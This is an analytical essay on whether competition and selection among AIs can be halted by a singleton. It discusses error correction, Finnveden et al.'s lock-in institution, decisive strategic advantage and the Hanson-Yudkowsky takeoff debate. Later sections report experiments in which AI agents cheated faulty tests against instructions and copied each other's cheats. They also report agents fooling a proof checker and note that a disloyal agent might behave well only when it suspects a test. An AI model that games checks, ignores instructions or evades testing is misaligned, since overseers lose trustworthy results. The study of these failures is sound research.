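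If Shulman is right, selection would help to build what the evolutionary objection rules out. It would favour minds that cooperate with their copies, and these minds would be unusually good at enforcing a worldwide agreement. They would also have a motive, since unrestrained competition would endanger them all. But he saw that the same methods could create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He also warned that the uploads might evolve inhuman values before they reached an agreement, so he recommended choosing and shaping the first uploads carefully.

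Hanson was not convinced. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that organisms and organizations share values much more closely on small scales than on large ones. The parts of one brain agree better than the members of a family, and the staff of a company agree better than the citizens of a nation. He suspected that this is because shared values are hard to maintain and bring only some of the benefits of coordination. Agents can coordinate badly even when their values are identical, and property, contracts and trade allow coordination between agents whose values differ. For example, an upload could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its computer.

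Hanson also thought that constant resets would hold back innovation. If copies stay in different jobs for years, each becomes a specialist, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. A superorganism that keeps resetting its workers to one master copy would have workers who are decent at every job but worse at each than the best specialist. He therefore expected uploads to form somewhat larger groups than humans do, but saw no reason for those groups to include the whole world.

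This is a strong argument against the idea that productivity alone would lead to a world-sized superorganism, but a weaker one against the inspection teams. Inspectors don't need to be the economy's most innovative workers, and they could remain fixed while everyone else specialized. A singleton might need only a small, stable core of enforcers. But those enforcers would have to keep up with whatever the specialists invented, which fixed minds might find difficult.

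### Cells that stopped competing

Evolution has many times merged competitors that once reproduced separately into a larger whole that reproduces as a unit. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called these mergers major transitions. Independent cells formed bodies, for example, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed.

Selection sometimes builds large units instead of breaking them up, because a group whose members don't fight each other can beat a group whose members do. *Fruit of Preterition*, a post about evolution and AI, calls one version of this process "Coalitional Darwinism". Unrelated replicators can merge into a new individual if they keep outsiders from exploiting them, police cheats among themselves, and suppress internal competition until they all reproduce together or not at all. Close relatives need less policing, because they already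 share most of their interests. Shulman's superorganisms would resemble a body in this respect, since their members are copies of one mind.

The post also gives a rough formula for when cheating persists inside such an individual. Chance affects which variants survive, and selection can reliably act on an advantage only if it is larger than about 1/N in a population of N. Suppose that a cheating part gains a fraction s in fitness and costs the whole r times as much. The cheat can then spread and persist if

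1 / (number of parts) ≤ s ≤ 1 / (r × number of wholes)

Cheats survive if their advantage falls between two limits. Below the lower limit, selection among the parts is too weak to spread them, and above the upper limit, selection among the wholes is strong enough to remove them. With a million parts, 10,000 wholes and r = 1, the limits are one in a million and one in 10,000.

A singleton is a population of one, so the upper limit disappears, which makes the major transitions an imperfect precedent. However, the model is a heuristic sketch, and its author claims only that such effects can exist in principle.

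In cancer, a body's cells start competing again, even though they all descend from one fertilized egg and begin with almost identical genes. A common origin therefore doesn't guarantee lasting cooperation. But size alone needn't make the problem worse. An elephant has dozens of times as many cells that could become cancerous as a human does, yet elephants die of cancer less often, probably because they evolved better defences.

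Unlike a body, a superorganism could replace every part with an exact copy of the original before the part had changed much. However, a tumour usually dies with its host because it can't run a body by itself, whereas a rogue group of copies inside a singleton might be able to run the civilization it had taken over.

### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi turned the dispute about coordination into a rough calculation. He identified three conditions, any of which might prevent an evolutionary future, the kind that almost nobody would have chosen:

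1. A world government bans practices that are competitive but harmful.
2. Independent powers coordinate strongly enough to do the same without a government.
3. Defence has such a strong advantage that each community can ignore its competitors.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explained that what matters is what people would have chosen beforehand. The people living in the resulting world will probably find it reasonable, because competition will have shaped their preferences too.

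Assadi's example of coordination without a government is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied. In the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots, then each moved along one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers monitored this themselves. It is a good example of cooperation without police, but everyone in Alanya could see who was in the wrong spot, whereas Hanson's sooners would be light-years away.

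Coordination would also be easier if people came to want the same things. Assadi suggests that some moral and political disagreements may be about facts that better evidence could settle, and that greater wealth may leave people with less to fight over. In Bostrom's account, if all advanced cultures came to share the same goals, they would count as one agency, and therefore as a singleton, even without a treaty.

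Assadi admits that the line between the first two conditions is blurred. He isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789. By Bostrom's definition, coordination strong enough to stop every violator would be a singleton whether there was one state or many.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three conditions, its probability is at least the probability that all three fail:

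P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose someone puts these probabilities at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The product is 0.18, so they should think an evolutionary future at least 18% likely. These numbers are only an illustration, and Assadi does not argue for any particular estimate. He argues that dismissing the possibility requires great confidence about the future. To get the product below 1% with three equal probabilities, a person would have to be at least 78% sure that each condition would hold, even assuming the earlier ones had failed.

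That assumption is easy to forget. Whatever prevented a world government, such as deep mistrust between the major powers, would probably also make voluntary coordination harder. If this increases the second probability from 0.6 to 0.8, the bound rises to 24%.

The calculation also assumes that competition will lead to an unwanted outcome if nothing stops it. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that selection among a few superintelligences would be weak, or with Millidge that competition tends to preserve human values, could reject that assumption and accept a lower figure. Assadi's estimate applies only if humanity survives and uncontrolled AIs don't seize power first. If the chance of such a disaster is 20%, the overall figure is 0.8 times 18%, or about 14%.

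The result is a lower bound because meeting one of the conditions doesn't guarantee success. A world government might never use its power to control competition, or might not last. Assadi notes that a government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time that the Earth can still support life. The evolutionary objection therefore affects the estimate. With the original numbers, and leaving out the risk of an earlier disaster, the chance of a world government is 40%. If a quarter of such governments eventually collapsed into uncontrolled competition, the total would rise by 10 percentage points to at least 28%. If all of them did, the total would be at least 58%.

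## The reply from error correction

Whether a world government would decay into uncontrolled competition depends partly on how much its parts change. Selection needs variants that pass on their differences. Living things keep producing such variants because cells make mistakes when they copy DNA, but a computer can copy a file and then check that every bit matches the original. If a singleton staffed itself with copies of one loyal AI that stayed identical, the mutant clone that Leitl predicted in 1998 would never appear.

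Even with exact copying, selection still acts on variants that already exist, because their differences are perfectly heritable. Suppose a singleton starts with equal numbers of two designs, and one leaves 1% more copies per generation. After about 1,390 generations, the faster design will outnumber the other by a million to one, even with no mutations. The reply therefore assumes that the singleton starts from one design, or that it controls how often each design copies itself. Error correction can then keep new variants out.

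### Voting among copies

The simplest kind of error correction is to keep several copies and change any that differ from the majority. A computer stores three copies of a file and compares them at regular intervals. If two copies have a 1 in some position and the third has a 0, the computer changes the 0 to a 1.

Suppose that, between one repair and the next, each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in that position. The vote fails only if at least two copies go wrong at once. Three different pairs could do this, so the chance is about

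3 × (1/1,000,000)² = 3 in a trillion

With five copies, three have to go wrong together. There are ten ways to choose the three, so the chance is about 10 × (1/1,000,000)³, or 1 in 10^17.

Suppose a stored mind takes up 10^15 bits (125 terabytes), and the computer repairs it every day for a billion years, which requires about 3.65 × 10^26 votes. With nine copies, the chance that any vote goes wrong is about 5%. With eleven, it is about one in six million. Keeping a file intact for a billion years therefore requires few copies, provided that somebody keeps replacing the hardware.

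All of this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-billion chance each day that a single event, such as a bug in the repair program, makes the same change in every copy. That is over 300 times the chance that three copies will fail separately, and adding copies does not reduce it. Even with eleven thousand copies, such an event would happen about once every 2.7 million years.

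The usual remedy is to make the copies less alike. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) wrote that engineers who want reliable transport between two islands should do more than add cables to a bridge. He suggested building a second bridge with a different design some distance away, then adding a tunnel, a ferry and a pair of airports. For software, he described having several programmers solve the same problem separately and letting their programs vote on the answer. This protects against one programmer's bug, but less well against mistakes that any programmer would be likely to make.

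### Replicators that break instead of evolving

Drexler worried that self-copying machines the size of bacteria could reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He wanted engineers to build them so that they couldn't evolve. Each machine would carry several copies of its instructions and repair any differences between them. A counter could limit how many times the machine copied itself, and the machine would stop working long before it was damaged enough to make a lasting mutation likely.

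He also pointed out that most computer programs fail when changed at random, whereas a random mutation often changes an organism only slightly. Organisms are good at evolving partly because they descend from ancestors that evolved. An engineer who designs a replicator from scratch can leave out the ability to evolve.

Encryption would make a replicator even more fragile, because one wrong bit would scramble all its instructions. Bostrom credited Drexler's book with this idea, but the book's chapter on dangerous replicators relies on redundancy and fragile programs instead. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky attributed the proposal to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded.

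Encryption is a good answer to the worry that a tiny error could delete a program's limit on copying and leave its other abilities intact. With encryption, an error that deletes the limit also deletes the ability to copy, but only if the limit is part of the encrypted program. A reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined nanobots that keep copying themselves until a separate circuit shuts them off. One fault in that circuit could start an exponentially growing swarm, without further evolution.

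A simpler safeguard is a checksum, a short number that a machine calculates from its instructions and compares with a stored value. If the two don't match, the machine doesn't copy itself, or even destroys itself. With a 64-bit checksum, a random change has about a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of going unnoticed. However, a fault in the checking mechanism could let every error through. Encryption avoids this weakness because a machine with scrambled instructions can't build anything, even if no check stops it.

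Freitas and Merkle (2004) recommended such safeguards in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They explained that replicators with these safeguards are "units of selection" rather than units of evolution, because they multiply and pass on their traits but never vary. One type may outgrow another, but no new type appears. They also repeated the warning that faulty robot arms could build more faulty arms, which no check on the instructions would catch. A factory could deal with this by measuring each new arm against a standard that the old arms didn't make.

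They added that a replicator becomes less safe as it learns from more varied sources and passes on more of what it has stored. This is a serious problem for a singleton, because its agents would have to do both.

### Values that last a million years

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (the same Shulman who proposed superorganisms and treaty inspectors) made the most detailed case that an institution could preserve its values despite this. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by such AIs and gave it the means to defend itself, it could keep pursuing any of a wide variety of values for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

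The institution would have to protect its calculations as well as its files. It could break each calculation into steps, run every step on several machines, and pass on the most common answer. The hardware needed per operation then grows with the logarithm of the total number of operations, so going from 10^20 to 10^40 operations only doubles it. Yudkowsky's logarithm reply had the same form, but this result rests on a mathematical theory that goes back to John von Neumann. The result assumes that most errors are independent.

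A written constitution would leave too much open. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a dilemma created by new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead, either emulated humans or AIs that have spent a long time learning what the founders meant. In an unclear case, the institution would start a fresh copy of a stored mind, explain the situation and ask for a judgment. The copy would have had no experiences since it was stored that could have changed its values.

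The explanation might change them, though, especially if the copy had a lot to learn about how the world had changed. The institution could therefore start many copies and give each one the evidence in a different order. If their verdicts depended on the order, something irrelevant was influencing them. Copies that had learned less could also question those that had learned more, and report it if the better-informed ones now wanted something the founders had clearly ruled out.

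Most of the institution's agents would have ordinary jobs, such as research or running a power station. The institution could reset some of them often. Others would need to build up experience, so their work would be checked by supervisors who engaged less deeply with the material than they did. If drift were random, the institution could give the same decision to many agents with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority.

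It would also test its agents in simulated emergencies, but a disloyal agent might behave well until it was sure it wasn't being tested. For example, it might wait until somebody showed it the two prime factors of an enormous number. The agent could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers who didn't know the factors couldn't stage that situation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising an agent whenever it receives such an unprecedented input, and developing tools that can detect an agent's intentions from its internal computations.

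If a particular argument kept changing the copies' values, the institution could keep its agents from hearing it. At the extreme, the institution could stop all philosophy, new technology and every other kind of social change. Bostrom thought such a static society undesirable, and Finnveden and colleagues don't recommend it either. But its possibility is one reason they are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilization that gives up on growth and discovery doesn't need to learn much.

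They consider the argument about storage solid and the argument about drift somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but admit they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

### Disasters, hackers and assumptions

Natural disasters would be a smaller danger to such an institution than to us. Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ruining civilization. At that rate, a society would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. But asteroids and supervolcanoes kill mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight. AIs with nuclear power could wait for the dust to settle, and they wouldn't catch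 diseases.

The institution might eventually meet aliens stronger than itself, though probably not for billions of years. In the very long run, usable energy will run out. Finnveden and colleagues are unsure about hacking, because a single attack might cause worldwide damage in a centralized world but not in a more divided one. That would be the worst kind of correlated error, because the attacker would be looking for weaknesses that the copies share.

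Finnveden and colleagues discuss whether such an institution is feasible, and don't predict that anyone will build one. They also assume that people will first learn to give AIs the intended goals. They think this is achievable with enough time, partly because a dominant institution wouldn't have to compete and could use slow and expensive methods. If people fail, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AIs will probably rule the world instead.

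They also leave open how much the choice of starting values matters. Societies that keep thinking about ethics might end up with similar values wherever they start. In that case, only societies that refused to think about ethics could preserve very different values. And they warn that constantly resetting AIs could do great harm if the AIs have experiences that matter morally.

The reply from error correction is stronger than a claim that copying is perfect, because it allows for agents that change and includes a way to catch them. Its weakness is that the supervisors, testers and judges might all be versions of a few designs, so an argument that can corrupt one may corrupt the rest. Giving them different experiences would help only if those experiences affected whether the argument worked.

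### Copying a file and preserving behaviour

Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but a program that runs correctly can still change its behaviour by learning. Drexler recognized that a flexible AI has to generate new ideas, test them and discard the bad ones. Without these abilities, he wrote, it would be "stupid, stubborn, or insane". Such an AI therefore needs some of the variation that he wanted to keep out of replicators.

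This is why Bostrom rejected prevention as the main way to control evolution. He mentioned learning, growth, recombined modules and ideas that agents pick up from each other as sources of change. A checksum doesn't help with any of these, because it would change whenever the agent learned anything.

Bostrom suggested in a footnote that agents could make "safety pacts". Before altering its own mind, an agent would give someone it trusted the power to undo the changes if that person thought the agent's earlier self would have disapproved. An upload could appoint a copy of itself, which would supervise the changes and could reverse them within some agreed period.

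The copy can judge better than any outsider what the original would have wanted. But it may not understand a change that depends on things it hasn't learned, and if it learns them to judge the change, it may change in the same way. It might also be too conservative, just as many twelve-year-olds would veto changes they would be glad of as adults.

Small changes could also add up. Suppose each new version appoints its own copy as the next overseer, and every overseer accepts only slight changes. Each step then looks harmless, but the hundredth version could be very different from the first. Freitas and Merkle describe a classification by the researcher Pavel Luksha, who measured how closely a replicator resembles both the original and its own parent. If every step is small and in a random direction, the typical distance from the original grows with the square root of the number of steps. After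 10,000 steps it is about 100 times the size of a single step. If the same unchanged overseer approves every version, the distance can't exceed what that overseer will accept. This favours the stored judges that Finnveden and colleagues propose over a chain of safety pacts, although such judges would understand less and less of a changing world.

### Selection among physical parts

Remmelt Ellen, who writes about AI risk, makes a stronger claim than Bostrom. He grants that computers can easily correct copying errors. But he thinks evolution is a physical process that acts on anything whose effects help it persist or multiply. He considers it a mistake to regard evolution as a slow algorithm that a clever AI could replace with a better one.

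That includes hardware, and a singleton would have a lot of it, such as mines, refineries, chip factories and data centres. These are a population of parts even if one AI runs them all. The AI also keeps learning, so it keeps producing new code, and code whose effects keep it in existence becomes more common. Ellen expects the system to converge over time on conditions that suit machines, and thinks those conditions would be lethal to humans.

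For example, suppose that chips last longer in cold, dry air, and that the singleton's planners keep copying the practices of whichever data centres break down least often. Practices that cool and dry the surroundings will then spread, even if nobody intended to change the climate. This could happen while every file remained a perfect copy.

One reply is that persisting isn't the same as evolving. Yudkowsky's point about stars applies here, since a long-lasting refinery doesn't produce offspring that also last. Ellen's process needs a way to pass on the features that worked. In the example, the planners do this by copying the practices of successful data centres, but they could stop or choose which practices to copy by a different standard. Ellen might answer that any sensible planner copies what works.

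Another reply is that selection may be too weak to overcome deliberate control, which doesn't have to be perfect. Ellen gives good reasons to think that the covariance in the Price equation between a part's features and its success will rarely be exactly zero, but he doesn't show that it will be large enough to overcome such control. Suppose a variant grows by 1% per generation relative to everything else, and inspectors find and remove 2% of its members each generation. Its relative numbers are then multiplied by 1.01 × 0.98, or about 0.99, so its share of the population shrinks.

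However, the inspectors have to recognize the variant. If nobody is measuring the humidity, they remove nothing. Ellen argues that any control program built into the AI would have such limits. He is probably right that no program could foresee all the effects of its parts, but a singleton that wanted to keep humans alive wouldn't have to. It could measure the air that people breathe and respond to changes. This works for harms that build up slowly and that the singleton still cares about, so it depends on the values of the agents that do the measuring.

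### Cheating among identical agents

Finnveden and colleagues expected different inputs to cause only relatively small differences between identical AIs. They also thought supervisors would notice any bug that seemed to be copying itself. Researchers can now look for such effects in teams of AI agents.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The agents used six models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, though most of the experiments used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program, but one of its tests contained a mistake that made every correct solution fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report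 the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams, with a shared file listing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that explained how code got accepted. With an empty file, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they had read the sentence, and 4 of 68 when they hadn't.

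In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because some problems could be more tempting, making agents more likely both to see a cheat and to cheat themselves. Other experiments avoided this by controlling what was in the file. When the file held no cheats, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, as did 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents and 9% of GPT-4.1 agents. With one accepted cheat in the file, the figures were 96% for Luna, 58% for Terra and 86% for GPT-4.1.

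Error-correcting codes would have detected nothing wrong with any of these agents. Each model's weights stayed fixed, and every agent in a team was an exact copy of the others. The agents behaved considerably differently only because they had read different things.

Voting wouldn't have helped either, because a majority vote strengthens whatever tendency most of the voters share. Suppose five copies of GPT-4.1 vote on whether to cheat. If each has an independent 9% chance of favouring it, a majority will favour it only about 0.6% of the time. But if all five have seen an accepted cheat, and each has an 86% chance of favouring it, a majority will do so about 98% of the time.

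Vaid tested how far cheating could spread by building 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. In the networks where nobody gave a warning, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

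This has some of the ingredients of natural selection. The agents varied, cheating passed between them through the shared record, and in the team experiments the automatic check gave successful cheats a label that made other agents more likely to copy them. But no agent got more computers or more copies of itself by cheating, so cheating spread by imitation rather than reproduction. If a singleton gave more computing power to agents whose work passed its checks, the cheats would also gain fitness in the ordinary sense.

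The agents' goals may not have changed either. In their written reasoning, many said the record suggested cheating was acceptable, so they may have concluded that the rule no longer applied. That is less alarming than a permanent change of values and probably easier to reverse. But an enforcer that wrongly believes it has permission to break the rules could do a singleton as much damage as a disloyal enforcer could.

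Vaid's teams had few of the defences that Finnveden and colleagues describe, and some that Vaid added worked well. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 when an honest agent had posted a warning, and 2 after two warnings. The warnings had to come early, because 82% of agents still cheated if the warning came after the check had accepted the cheat.

An AI reviewer supervising the workers, and using the same model, read 172 cheats and approved only one, so reading them did not corrupt it. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, although nearly all the cheats were labelled "rejected". Catching cheats is therefore not enough if other agents can still study them. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

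The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. A singleton could presumably pick its most resistant model, but it would have to test that model in many settings. In another experiment Vaid mentions, an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results give limited information about how often one arises on its own. One did in a group of 100 DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. An agent found it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true, and the automatic checker accepted the proof. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library,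 where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems.

An agent's inclinations can also affect which behaviours it picks up. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that spread unwanted behaviour through a message board. It adds that they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat. A singleton whose agents had no such inclination might be much less vulnerable to this kind of spread, but a few curious agents could be enough to start it.

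Resetting the agents was among the most effective measures. When the same agents went on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When fresh agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect had gone. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. These experiments lasted a few rounds, while a singleton would have to keep its agents loyal for millions of years. It could reset them as often as it liked, but to do their jobs they would need some of what earlier agents had learned, and somebody would have to decide what was safe for them to read.

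## The reply from decisive advantage

Finnveden and colleagues propose safeguards for a power that already rules the world, but Leitl had argued that no such power would appear. A defender of the singleton can answer that one project may get so far ahead that it wins before selection among rivals has much effect.

A small evolutionary advantage can take more than a thousand generations to spread through a population. If an AI project could disarm every rival within a year of its breakthrough, the contest would probably end long before such an advantage could spread. On this reply, advanced agents would still compete and some would grow faster than others, but the competition could end early, in favour of whoever happened to be ahead. An early end would also limit value erosion, because competition would have had less time to reshape the winner's values, though those values might have been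 terrible to begin with.

### From the leading force to decisive strategic advantage

Drexler made most of this argument in 1986. In *Engines of Creation*, he expected a "leading force", some organization probably controlled by one or more governments, to be the first to build assemblers, machines that put things together atom by atom. Because assemblers could build more assemblers, the leading force could have plenty of them within days, and it could already have designed weapons for them to make. He expected AI to have similar effects, since AI systems that build better AI systems would bring "an explosion of capability".

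During the Cold War, a country could be several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance. With fast replicators or advanced AI, Drexler thought, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". He admitted that nobody could predict the outcome of an open-ended arms race between powers that all had assemblers. But he thought the leading force would probably gain an overwhelming, if temporary, military advantage before such a race could start. If the leader wasn't sure of winning a long race, it would probably use that advantage to stop anyone from catching up.

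He cared about this mainly because of defence. He wanted to build "active shields", automated defences that would fight dangerous replicators as an immune system fights germs. He couldn't say whether a shield would withstand an enemy with the resources of half a continent. But once the leading force had no equals, the shields would face only what somebody could build in secret inside the protected territory. In the terms of the evolutionary objection, victory would end external selection but leave the leading force to police its own territory.

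Drexler did not recommend conquest. Suppressing dangerous research by force would mean occupying hostile countries with nuclear weapons, which he called "hardly a safe policy". He also doubted that the conqueror would watch the whole world forever. A rival that saw a breakthrough coming might also attack while it still could.

In 2005 Bostrom cited Drexler's book when he suggested that an agency with a decisive lead could form a singleton. The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, he defined it as a lead, in technology and other things, big enough for an actor to "achieve complete world domination". An actor with such a lead might choose not to use it. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it neither conquered the Soviet Union nor stopped it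 from building a bomb.

Bostrom thought the outcome depended largely on the speed of the "takeoff", the rise from roughly human intelligence to something far beyond it. In six technology races between the superpowers in the twentieth century, including those for the atomic bomb and the satellite, he found that the runner-up was between one month and five years behind. If a takeoff lasts a few days, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

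A takeoff of about a year may or may not give one project a decisive advantage. In Bostrom's example, an AI needs nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. If one project has a six-month lead, its AI becomes strongly superintelligent when its rival is six months into its own takeoff and still three months short of the nine-month point. The leader gains a decisive advantage even though the two takeoffs overlap.

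### The debate of 2008

People already disagreed about whether AI could improve that fast. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog for several weeks in late 2008, and their posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They used "foom" to mean an AI suddenly improving itself.

In a post called "Stuck In Throat", Hanson summarized what he took Yudkowsky to expect. Some time in the next few decades, somebody builds a rather stupid AI that, unlike people, can redesign its own mind. It improves slowly at first, and few people notice. Then it goes from much stupider than a human to much smarter in less than a week, and can take over the world without warning. Hanson found the speed the hardest part to believe, because it was far faster than any earlier growth. The speed mattered because a week is much shorter than both the lead one team usually has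 over another and the time others need to react.

Hanson's best evidence was the career of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer. Engelbart realized by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and then use those to build better ones still. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group could ever take over the world by improving its own tools, this one looked like a good candidate, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if Engelbart had been able to see modern software.

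Yudkowsky attributed most of the difference to "recursivity", his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes a means of producing more. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A computer mouse saves a programmer some time but doesn't make the programmer better at having ideas, whereas an AI that improved its own ability to do research would become better at having them. This is a good reason to expect AI to have a larger effect than Engelbart's tools. It is less helpful for predicting how quickly that effect would come, since humans took tens of thousands of years to spread across the Earth.

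Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a technological race gets ahead. A few crucial design choices, or an advantage that grows with each win, would widen the gap. Leaks, shared standards and dependence on other firms would narrow it. He noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry spread much more evenly. He attributed the more even spread mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with every condition and added several, but the two disagreed about which would matter most for AI.

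Hanson, for instance, thought ignorance might hold AI back more than poor design did. He sympathized with the researcher Douglas Lenat, who had concluded that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. In Lenat's Cyc project, people were typing in common-sense knowledge by hand. If Lenat was right, no redesign would make an AI brilliant in a week. Hanson and Lenat were partly right, since language models did need vast amounts of knowledge and improved over years of heavy spending. But the models got that knowledge by training on existing text, which was far quicker than typing it in. An AI that knows most of what people have written no longer has Lenat's problem, so Yudkowsky's argument is now about what happens when such an AI takes over AI research.

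### Whether expecting a winner starts a war

Hanson's second objection did not depend on his forecast. "Total Tech Wars" answers a scenario in which one state is a day ahead in running uploaded researchers. Yudkowsky suggested that the uploads might speed themselves up to 100,000 times human speed within an hour, and to a million times in another hour. The state could share its methods, but it would have to trust that none of its partners was hiding a trick that ran uploads ten times faster.

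Hanson replied that people can describe almost any new technology as a war, since some gain more from it than others. A group that believes its opponents want total victory won't share anything with them, and puts all its resources into growing and fighting. Its opponents then have to do the same. He wrote that total war is "a self-fulfilling prophecy". He also thought that governments tend to overestimate the advantage of being first, and that they had wasted a great deal of money on such races.

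He granted that uploading could make one group extremely powerful. If the last breakthrough came when computers were already very cheap, whoever made it could suddenly replace most workers. But if the software was ready before computers were cheap enough, uploads would replace people gradually as prices fell, and no group would necessarily get far ahead.

Yudkowsky answered that a prophecy can fulfil itself only in certain conditions, and distinguished three cases:

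1. Progress is smooth enough that nobody can take everything, even if competitors keep their discoveries secret.
2. Progress is steeper, so that one competitor will dominate if they all keep secrets, but not if they share.
3. Progress contains "upward cliffs", so that one more discovery can give a competitor the option of taking over the world even if everyone has shared until then.

Expectations decide the outcome only in the second case. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably belonged there and AI in the third. In "Singletons Rule OK", written the next day, he added that a cliff is a fact about technology rather than a moral attitude, and that an agent at the top might choose not to harm anyone. But an AI that was indifferent to people, and valued trade at 10 and taking over at 1,000, would take over whether or not anyone had ever talked about war.

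Hanson said that he would then need a very good argument that AI was so different from every earlier technology, and that he was still waiting for one. He added that a project that announced a takeover plan might provoke a serious conflict even if AIs could not take over easily. This seems right whichever of them was right about takeoff, because foreign governments would be responding to the plan. But if AIs could take over easily, keeping the plan quiet would not change that.

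Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about singletons themselves. Hanson agreed that people might well want one if they could choose the kind, but he feared that creating it might take a war. Yudkowsky thought that a future without a singleton would waste most of its resources on defence and a race for space, and that nobody could stop a sadist from torturing captive minds in a remote star system.

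James Miller, who also wrote for the debate, suggested that Hanson and Yudkowsky were discussing different periods. Hanson was describing the time after uploading, when perhaps no group would dominate, and Yudkowsky the time around an intelligence explosion, when one probably would. If those periods are far apart, both forecasts could come true. In that case, competition would not end early. Selection could act on the competitors throughout the first period, before one of them won permanently.

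### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose that two projects follow the same path, with one some distance behind the other, and that capability doubles at a steady rate. Then

leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(lead / doubling time)

The lead in months stays the same, but how much it is worth depends on how fast both projects are moving.

| Capability doubles every | One-week lead | Two-month lead | Six-month lead |
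|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.01 times | 1.12 times | 1.4 times |
| Four months | 1.04 times | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| Month | 1.17 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| Week | 2 times | about 400 times | about 67 million times |

A six-month lead that hardly matters at today's speed could therefore become overwhelming if progress sped up, even if the leader did nothing better than its rival.

Growth that speeds up has the same effect. Suppose each doubling of capability takes half as long as the one before (four years, then two, then one, and so on), and the follower stays four years behind the leader. When the leader finishes its first doubling, the follower is just starting its own, so the leader is twice as capable. Three and three-quarter years later, the leader has doubled four more times and the follower still hasn't finished its first doubling, so the leader is more than 16 times as capable.

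Theft and caution both reduce the lead. If capability doubles monthly and spies can steal whatever the leader knew two months ago, a six-month lead shrinks to two months and the leader's advantage falls from 64-fold to 4-fold. If spies copied its newest model, the leader would have no advantage until it built a successor. A leader that stopped for three months to test its AI would see its advantage fall from 64-fold to 8-fold.

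A slowdown has a similar effect. If a project's capability doubles monthly until it reaches a certain level and yearly after that, a leader with a six-month lead is 64 times as capable as its rival when it reaches that level. By the time the rival gets there six months later, the leader is only 1.4 times as capable. The leader would have had to use its advantage within those six months, ideally at the start.

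### Keeping secrets

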